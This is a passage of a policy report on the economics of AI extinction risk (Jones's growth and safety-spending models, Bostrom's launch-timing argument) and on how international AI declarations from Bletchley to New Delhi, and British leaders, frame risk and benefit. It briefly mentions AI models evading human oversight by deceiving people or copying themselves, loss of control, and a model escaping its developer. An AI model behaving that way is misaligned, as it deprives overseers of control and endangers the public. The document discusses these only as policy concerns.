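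Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, or immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

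| Flattening of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, while longer life justifies a large one. This is because wealth has diminishing returns, but a lower death rate benefits people in the same way as a lower risk of extinction, by keeping them alive.

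By the author's calculation from Jones's formula, at γ = 2 halving mortality would justify a 26 percent risk of extinction even if AI added no growth. Medical gains therefore account for nearly all of the 29 percent risk in the table. If safer, specialized AI could halve mortality by itself, the largest risk worth taking for the extra growth would fall to about 4 percent. How much people would lose from a limit on superintelligence thus depends mostly on how much medical progress would continue under it.

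In Jones's first model in *The AI Dilemma*, people who do without AI never get any richer. Houlden (2024) extends the model by adding ordinary growth, which weakens the case for a large gamble on AI. Houlden also includes the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. An error in the code affected the first results on pausing, and in the corrected version a pause is best for some parameter values.

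### Two countries with unequal gains

Jones models humanity as a single decision-maker. The following example, calculated for this report, divides the decision between two countries. They start with equal consumption and populations, and both set v at 6. Both would perish in the same catastrophe, so δ is 1 percent a year for each. But AI makes the first country grow by 10 percent a year and the second by only 5 percent, perhaps because the companies that own the AI are all in the first.

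The first country wants 40 years of use, as before. The second wants none, because its growth would be below vδ, or 6 percent, the rate at which it breaks even. Under the first country's preferred policy, its own expected utility rises from 6 to 6.70, while the second country's falls from 6 to 5.36. The two governments can therefore want opposite policies even if they agree on every fact about the danger.

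A transfer could reconcile the two countries. After 40 years, the first would consume 54.6 times as much as at the start, and the second 7.4 times as much. If the first handed over about a fifth of its consumption, the second would have 19.1 times its original consumption, just enough to make up for the risk. The first would still be better off than without AI, with an expected utility of 6.54. But the second would have to accept the danger now and trust a much richer country to pay later. The first has a reason to offer the deal only if the second can stop it from going ahead with AI or penalize it in some other way.

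The 6 percent threshold applies when both countries start with equal wealth. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble for a higher living standard, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the example, if the second country started with less than 37 percent of the first country's consumption, its v would be below 5, and it would want some use of AI even at 5 percent growth. This reasoning suggests that the firmest objections would come from rich countries without their own AI industry.

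### How much to spend on safety

A government might also pay to make advanced AI safer, accepting that someone will build it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person.

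The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Research can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's output on research would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

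That is an enormous sum for a third of a percentage point, and the figure depends on guesses about how well safety research works. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

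This model also has a single decision-maker, and the result changes greatly if several countries decide separately. By the author's calculation, the first dollar of spending in Jones's baseline buys safety worth about $4.20 to everyone together. If five equally large and rich countries share that benefit, the one that pays gets only about 85 cents of it, so a government that counts only its own citizens would spend nothing. All five governments would make the same choice, although all would be better off if each spent 15.8 percent. This result supports an agreement to pay for research jointly, and it holds even if no country is racing another.

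### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts far larger risks than Jones does at γ = 2 or 3. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day and a superintelligence might cure aging.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 years if a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching now gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that AI would cure aging. If AI added only 20 years to life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

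But people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant fraction each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. The table applies his formula to an initial risk of 50 percent, with later years of life weighted the same as earlier ones.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
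| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If safety research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. If it makes progress very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when progress is between these extremes, or when the initial risk is extremely high.

Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, since they can then study it and use it to help. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He can imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a limited time, but he fears a global prohibition might become permanent. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and advises readers in a preface to the version he posted online not to fixate on the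 numbers.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out what a regulator could promise without that measurement. It models the 18 months that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates AI would take to advance from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything. In the group's example, advancing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control.

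In Gan's main alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats its original development schedule. Because available computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for that schedule, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as in Gan's scenario, however, no policy can keep the danger close to 1 percent a month without delaying AI by more than a year.

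Better safety research may also tempt people to launch AGI sooner. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that actors who care only about their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity. A state that gives away its safety methods to protect everyone may therefore not always reduce the danger.

### How far the estimates diverge

Jones's growth rate of 10 percent is far above what most forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median member of each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, while official and private long-run forecasts were about 1.7 percent. The institute also asked about a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses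 people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 if it happened. AI experts expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. By contrast, Houlden cites a 2021 estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson of a 30 percent chance that growth will exceed 30 percent a year.

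These differences change how much risk is acceptable. Using Jones's second model with γ = 2 and no medical benefit, the author calculates that a permanent rise in growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent justifies a one-time extinction risk of at most 1.2 percent. A rise to 5.3 percent justifies at most 2.5 percent.

Estimates of the danger diverge even more. Jones uses a baseline of 1 percent over a decade, but he also cites the survey of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues rely on. The median estimate in that survey was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent within 18 months implies an average yearly danger about 92 times the 1 percent a year in Jones's first model. However, the figures don't all measure the same thing. Humanity could survive a loss of control, and the 75 percent applies only to a world in which AI develops at full speed.

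One can't choose the growth and risk estimates separately because, as Jones notes, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity. Someone who expects modest growth because AI will stay fairly weak should also expect less danger. Someone who promises 10 percent growth can't fairly combine it with a risk estimate for today's chatbots.

### Guesses, future generations and consent

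The probabilities are guesses, so calculating with them may seem pointless. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey of AI researchers because many of its questions took the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. Such questions may well raise the estimates, although this doesn't show that the true risk is low.

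In Jones's first model, people should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent, so a guess isn't good enough. Suppose the two risks are equally likely. By the author's calculation, people who must decide without knowing which is right should use AI for about 7.5 years, which raises their expected utility from 6 to only 6.04. If they can find out first, it rises to 6.35, a gain almost ten times as large. This is a good argument for the common testing standards that Altman and Amodei requested.

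Future generations drop out of Jones's first model but matter in his second. In the second model, at γ = 3, a planner who gives the future much more weight would accept only a 0.9 percent risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth without longer lives, but a 91 percent risk if AI also halved mortality. The second figure is so high because the extra years of life add up over an almost endless future, and because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality keeps the population growing faster.

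Bostrom's 97 percent threshold depends on counting only people who are already alive. Suppose that, unless AI kills everyone, a hundred more generations of the same size will each live for 80 years, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. If their years count equally, the threshold falls to about 14 percent, and with a thousand generations it falls below 2 percent. This arithmetic, again the author's own, leaves out the chance that superintelligence would improve those later lives or protect them from other dangers.

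One defense of Bostrom in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the interests of living people may be one part of a fuller moral view. That justifies studying those interests separately, but not acting on them alone. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent under present circumstances.

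Governments don't need to care about the distant future to take the risk of extinction seriously. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies can't base policy on the value of all future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by those alive now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones likewise gives future people no weight in his 15.8 percent estimate, which rises to 29.5 percent if he adds future people equal in number to the present population.

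The question of consent is harder to answer with such models. Bostrom's patient chooses the operation for herself, whereas a few companies and governments would choose superintelligence for everyone. He recognizes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. Jones touches on the problem when he writes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no part in the decision.

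Not everyone consents to delaying AI either, and a delay may deprive a dying person of her only chance of a cure. Still, most people think failing to rescue someone is morally different from exposing her to a new danger. An average of expected benefits does not account for that difference.

If utility is logarithmic, a large enough payment can in principle compensate people for any risk short of certain death, as it did for the second country. At γ = 2, however, utility can never rise above 7, and people already have 6 without AI. By the paper's calculation, no payment could then compensate them for a risk of extinction above one in seven, unless AI also lengthened their lives.

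## How international declarations word risk and benefit

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments agreed on a series of joint texts on AI at four summits and in the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Governments sometimes negotiate the wording of such texts for months, and they put no numbers on either the growth they hope for or the danger they fear. Almost all the texts start with the benefits. They differ much more in how severe a harm the governments were willing to name.

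### Bletchley and the first UN resolution

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. The UK Government published the agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its first sentence is about "enormous global opportunities", and its second makes a version of the condition claim, that people should develop and use AI safely to realize these opportunities. The gravest warning, in the fourth paragraph, is that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were concerned about both misuse and trouble controlling systems that don't do what people intend, and they were especially worried about hacking and biotechnology. Neither the declaration nor any of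 the later texts mentions extinction.

The declaration also argues briefly that states can best deal with many of the risks together because these risks are "inherently international in nature". Neither the declaration nor the later summit texts include the premise that rivalry between states makes AI more dangerous, perhaps because few governments would sign such a statement about their own competition.

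The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence about them and develop domestic policies that could differ with "national circumstances". They also recognized the importance of regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Maximising benefits is more demanding than taking risks into account, since a government can take a risk into account and then accept it.

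Four months later the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), reports that the Assembly adopted it without a vote, with the backing of more than 120 other states. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), presents AI as a way to speed up progress towards all 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. The harms it lists include discrimination, unreliable information and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. The closest it comes to describing a catastrophe is "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". It also lists slower progress towards the 17 goals as a possible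 result of bad AI, so much of the harm it describes is the loss of AI's expected benefits.

The resolution is worded so that safety and benefit can hardly conflict. It attributes the benefits to AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy, and the harms to AI that people design or use improperly or maliciously. It gives governments no guidance on the difficult case, a system that is very useful but that nobody knows to be safe. The Assembly also wanted standards for safe AI to "promote, not hinder" digital transformation, which in effect denies the claim that there is a trade-off between safety and benefit.

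The resolution is firmer than any of the summit texts in one respect, because the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Like the summit declarations, though, the resolution is not legally binding. The Assembly also encouraged states to have systems tested before release and to give users a way to report incidents. Much of the rest asks states to help developing countries with technology, money and training. This is not the exchange claim, because those countries aren't asked for restraint in return.

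### Seoul and the Global Digital Compact

The second summit took place in South Korea in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and a longer statement by the ministers of 27 countries and the EU. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not single out any harm. The ministers, however, wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. No other text in the series describes loss of control in such detail. The ministers also wanted AI to "revolutionize productivity" in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

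The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Such thresholds could have given governments a way to decide which models were too dangerous to release. At the same summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below such thresholds. On paper, the companies went further than the ministers. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not on either list of governments that signed at Seoul.

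In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. It opens with the technology's promise and then recognizes new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known. Its wording on AI softened during the negotiations. The fifth objective in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the final version, states undertake to enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity, a commitment a government can claim to be meeting already. *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, reports that successive revisions made the text increasingly vague to secure a broad consensus. But the Compact did include concrete decisions to create a scientific panel on AI and to start a regular dialogue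 about it among governments.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the list of signatories, is mostly about access for poorer countries, jobs, energy and market concentration. One three-sentence paragraph covers safety. Its first sentence makes the benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", which is the plainest condition claim in any of these texts. The only risk the paragraph mentions is to the integrity of information. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. They started a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on work.

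Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not. Michal Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". This explanation fits the American government, whose vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his Paris speech. The British government gave a different reason at the time, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

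India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), starts from the belief that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". This puts a condition on AI's promise, but the condition is now sharing instead of safety. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. In the closest passage, on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, the signatories recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. States mostly "take note" of things that others may choose to join or use, such as a charter on access to AI and a network of scientific institutions.

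The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated February 10, is almost identical to the final text, so leaders had little left to negotiate when they arrived. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration at the end of a week that was stronger on investment than on binding commitments. Britain also returned as a signatory, and Russia and Iran joined. Three later endorsements brought the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026), which described the declaration as a framework for assessing and addressing the effects of advanced AI. The declaration's text hardly supports that description.

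### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly set up the two bodies promised in the Compact, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. States adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus after months of negotiations, according to *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025).

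The Panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It must write an assessment every year and present it to the Assembly and to the Dialogue, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss how to cooperate. The Panel's job covers both risk and benefit, since it must cover research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, according to a passage of the resolution quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. The Panel summarizes and analyzes existing research, so what it can learn about the strongest models depends heavily on what their developers and outside testers publish.

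A late draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limits the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military AI. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI has the same limit. This makes agreement easier, but it leaves out the military advantage that gives states a reason to race to develop AI.

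### The texts side by side

| Text | What comes first | Gravest harm named | Benefit named | What states take on | Who joined or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Benefit | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or failures of control | Well-being, peace and prosperity | Joint research on risks and policies at home | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
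| First General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Benefit | Accidents and malicious actors | Progress on the 17 development goals | Help for developing countries; no use of AI that violates human rights | Adopted without a vote |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Safety, in a list of three goals | None in particular | Human well-being | Cooperation between safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU; not China |
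| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Benefit, then a first part on safety | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades oversight | Productivity and better public services | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU; not China |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Benefit | New risks for humanity, some unknown | Progress for people and planet | A scientific panel and a dialogue | Adopted by the General Assembly over Russian objections |
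| Paris statement, February 2025 | Benefit | Threats to the integrity of information; inequality | Sustainable growth and wider access | A public-interest platform; studies of energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; the US and Britain refused |
| Resolution on the Panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | Benefit | None in the Panel's task | None in the Panel's task | A yearly assessment and a yearly meeting | Adopted by consensus |
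| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Benefit | None | Economic and social development | Taking note of voluntary schemes | 91 countries and organizations, with the US, China, Britain and Russia |

### From safety to opportunity

After 2024, the warnings about AI in governments' summit statements quickly became milder. Governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and of models that copy themselves in Seoul. In Paris they warned of unreliable information, and in New Delhi the only harm from AI they named was its growing demand for energy and natural resources.

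One likely reason is that many more countries took part. A country without advanced AI companies can do little to stop a dangerous model from being built abroad, but it may gain a lot from cheap access to good ones. The Assembly's resolution of March 2024 supports this explanation. It came between Bletchley and Seoul, when safety concerns were most prominent at the summits, and the same American administration supported it and both summit declarations. Yet the resolution, which needed the consent of nearly every country, did not mention catastrophe. The later summits therefore moved towards language about AI that was already normal at the UN.

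The change of government in Washington in January 2025 was probably another reason. The new administration refused the Paris statement, which supported global governance, and accepted the New Delhi declaration, which respected "national sovereignty" and relied on voluntary measures. The hosts also had their own aims. These causes are hard to separate because there were only four summits, and the membership, the host and the American government all changed at about the same time.

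In 2026, seven months after New Delhi, governments spoke of the danger again at the Security Council, but they did not put it back into any text they signed together.

### A new era, inevitability and contradiction

Natorski found three ideas that organize multilateral texts on AI. The texts came from the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7, the Council of Europe, NATO and a series of summits on military AI.

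He calls the first epochalism, the belief that AI opens a new era in which old solutions no longer work. The first military AI summit, for example, declared that AI "is influencing and changing our world fundamentally". On this view, states need new rules or must update their old ones.

The second idea is determinism, the belief that AI is coming whatever anyone does. The OECD's 2019 recommendation said that AI was transforming societies and the world of work and would probably do so increasingly. If so, governments can try to steer AI, but it makes little sense for them to ask whether they want it.

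Natorski calls the third idea dialectics, the habit of embracing contradictions such as opportunity and risk, or innovation and regulation. Together with inevitability, it presents governments with a choice. They can act to seize the opportunities and avoid the risks, or do nothing while AI arrives anyway, probably with bad results. Put this way, acting is obviously better, but the choice leaves out the option of not building some kinds of AI at all. Bengio objected to this sort of reasoning at the Security Council.

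Natorski illustrates the three ideas with quotations but does not count how often they occur, so his study shows that they appear in important texts but not how dominant they are. It covers events only until mid-2025. The New Delhi declaration fits his first two ideas well. Its signatories call AI an "inflection point" and write that today's choices will shape "the AI-enabled world", which assumes that such a world will come and leaves open only what it will be like. The third idea is absent because the declaration presents no risk that could contradict the opportunity.

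The three ideas push states towards cooperation less strongly than one might expect. Natorski found that states set the agenda, negotiated the final texts and kept control over how to carry them out. Most of the processes invite companies and civil society, but don't give them the equal say that the idea of a new era for everybody might imply. When the Council of Europe drafted its convention on AI, the states held the most sensitive talks behind closed doors, at the request of the United States. The contradiction between risk and opportunity can also lead states either towards cooperation or away from it. In the negotiations on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, some countries argued for universal cooperation, while others, including Russia and Iran, wanted each state to keep control over its own rules.

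### Whether two-sided wording helps states agree

The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence that mentioning economic benefit alongside risk helps countries coordinate on AI. A government that wants AI for its economy would find it hard to sign a text solely about catastrophe. Because the declaration begins with prosperity, the United States and China could both sign its warning, and that had practical consequences. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the first two summits with an international scientific report on advanced AI, national safety institutes in countries such as Britain and the United States, and the companies' promises in Seoul. The paper is not entirely independent, since Bengio, who chaired the scientific report, is one of its thirty authors, and it drew on a workshop with people who had organized the summits. Still, the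 report, the institutes and the promises all came after the summits began.

None of the declarations includes guidance for governments on what to do when safety and benefit conflict. States never admit in them that safety might require giving something up, a trade-off Altman openly claimed in 2026. The Seoul thresholds might have forced states to admit it, because a limit on risk would sometimes rule out a profitable model, but the next summit's statement doesn't include the thresholds.

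UN member states can also adopt resolutions by consensus without settling their disagreements. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted both the American resolution and a Chinese one without a vote. States then split into two groups of friends, one of around 70 countries led by the United States and Morocco and another of around 80 led by China and Zambia. According to Natorski, the split tended to be between the Global North and the Global South.

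The last two summits suggest that mentioning both risk and benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for bringing states together. The Paris statement mentioned both, if only just, and the United States refused to sign it. The New Delhi declaration mentioned only the benefits and received more endorsements than any other summit text. Even Russia and Iran, which Natorski lists among the consistent opponents of AI resolutions at the UN, accepted it. The declaration probably gained more support from asking almost nothing of states than from its wording on risk and benefit. For example, it asked them to take note of a charter that was itself voluntary.

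The number of signatures is a poor measure of coordination. A better measure is whether a declaration sets a task that somebody can later check. At Bletchley, the states agreed to support shared research and to meet again, and they did both. In Seoul, ministers wanted proposals on thresholds by a certain date, so anyone can check the Paris statement and see that it contains none. Wording that covers both risk and benefit helps when it gets governments to accept such a task, but otherwise it mostly lets them sign without choosing between the two.

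### What the summits should cover

Just before the Paris meeting, Velasco and colleagues considered three options for the scope of future summits. They believe that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable AI systems, and that the summits would lose their purpose if they covered everything. They cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they think succeeded partly because its scope was clear.

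The narrowest option is to discuss only the governance and safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley. Governments could then concentrate on the critical risks, but countries hoping to gain from AI might find the meetings too negative. A second option is to also discuss the opportunities advanced AI offers, such as faster scientific discovery, and how to give everyone fair access to them, as at Seoul. This option would attract more participants and still keep the focus on advanced AI.

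The widest option also covers AI issues that don't depend on advanced systems, such as ordinary misinformation, culture and the future of work. France chose this option. It includes more people, but the paper warns that it would draw the summits into broader disputes, like those about social media, and shift attention from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies.

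One proposal is to split each summit into two tracks. In the first, countries with significant capabilities in advanced AI would meet with the leading companies to discuss cross-border risks and how to bring their rules closer together. In the second, a wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. This plan would have suited 2026 quite well, because ninety-one governments and organizations could have endorsed a text about access while a smaller group kept working on thresholds.

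But the split disadvantages the countries in the second track. They may suffer as much as anyone if a model escapes from its developer, yet they would be left out of the talks where governments discuss how to prevent it. They would also find it harder to bargain, since the people who want restraint and the people who want access would be in separate talks. And a host that cared only about opportunities could neglect the first track, as India's summit came close to doing.

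## How states use the argument to claim leadership

Many governments cite the dangers and benefits of AI in their own speeches to claim leadership, while addressing one another as equals in joint declarations. A leadership claim is a state's argument that it should set the rules, host the institutions or stay ahead in the technology.

Leaders make this claim in at least four ways. They offer to convene other states, promise to keep their country ahead in the technology, present their own regulation as an example, or speak for countries that have been left out. A convener needs other governments to trust it enough to attend. A country that wants to stay ahead needs chips, electricity and researchers, but can go without anyone's approval for quite a while. A country leads through regulation only if other states copy its rules or foreign companies follow them to reach its market. It can speak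 for countries that have been left out only if they agree that it represents them.

### Britain as the host

A week before the Bletchley summit, British prime minister Rishi Sunak used both the benefits and the dangers of AI to argue that Britain should bring other countries together. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he described a model that might predict heart attacks, strokes and Parkinson's disease from a picture of the eye. He then listed dangers ranging from cyberattacks to humanity losing control of AI completely, and read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this, and that some experts think it will never happen. But he argued that Britain could not act alone because AI "does not respect borders".

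After making the usual case for international coordination, Sunak explained why Britain should be at the center of it. He said Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, more than any other country had spent, and that the leading companies had given it privileged access to their models. Britain would therefore set up the world's first AI Safety Institute and share the results. He described the danger as one facing all of humanity, but he said this plan was right economically as well as morally, because being "a global leader in safe AI" would attract jobs and investment to Britain.

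These two aims don't have to conflict, since a foreign government can use British test results even if the jobs go to London. But if leadership in safety attracts investment, other governments have a reason to compete for it. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the US embassy in London about AI threats that "could endanger the very existence of humanity", according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023). The US government announced its own safety institute that day, and Harris claimed in her speech that America could build a global consensus on AI in a way no other country could.

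This competition was useful. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their safety institutes. Sunak made the condition claim in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*: "To get the upside we must ensure it's safe". He also noted that many countries had followed Britain's example. Britain had set up a testing body rather than pass a law, since Sunak had questioned how anyone could write laws for something they did not fully understand.

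Britain has continued to claim leadership since its change of government. In November 2025 Keir Starmer confirmed that Britain would host the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. The UK government's announcement, *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, focused on growth and trade and did not mention AI. But in 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, wrote an essay that compared the danger from AI to Hiroshima and argued that Britain was well placed to bring states together. She also expected the United States to step back from its old role as a global referee. The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* points out that shared rules are hardest to agree on in such a world.

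Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, made AI central to the plan. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) promised to explain how Britain would deliver "leadership in a changing world", ten years after the vote to leave the European Union. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reported that he said AI could help cure cancer and would be the key to economic development, but also called it a multiplier of risk. His historical example was the first industrial revolution, which began in the north of England and made workers' lives much worse before improving them.

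Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker". The Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* gives his reasons as close ties with Washington, improving ties with the EU, and decent relations with China and India. His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, presented the plan to the Security Council the next day. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he asked for rigorous tests of the strongest models, for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, and for better defenses against attacks that these measures fail to prevent. He said the G20 presidency would work towards one set of global principles and standards, and he denied that states must choose between progress and safety.

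By the end of November, the plan was called the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders are to meet in November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the plan has four parts: people must be able to intervene in AI systems, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must assess how well companies manage the risks, and the public must benefit. Burnham based the warning on a letter from his own institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Its staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he admitted that the world could not wait a year for the summit before acting.

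Burnham's model is the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles and each country then put them into practice. The comparison gives reason to think the method could work, but less reason to think states will be motivated to use it, because in 2008 the crisis had already hit the governments involved. Burnham can point to a recent cyberattack on his welfare ministry, which he believes was carried out with AI, but he is mostly asking states to act before the worst happens.

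Britain also can't match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, and has instead tried to put itself at the center of the conversation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Having no large lead to protect makes it a more credible broker, but it also has little to withhold if the big powers refuse. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis, says that the compact would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. One person close to the discussions proposed something like a coalition of the willing, and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

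A coalition without the United States or China could still coordinate its own testing and incident reports, but it would not cover the developers that worry Burnham most. Chinese officials might also well doubt his claim to be a neutral broker, because he and Miliband both said that the British institute works closely with the United States and its leading laboratories, which is how Britain gets to see their models.

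### The United States and the race to stay ahead

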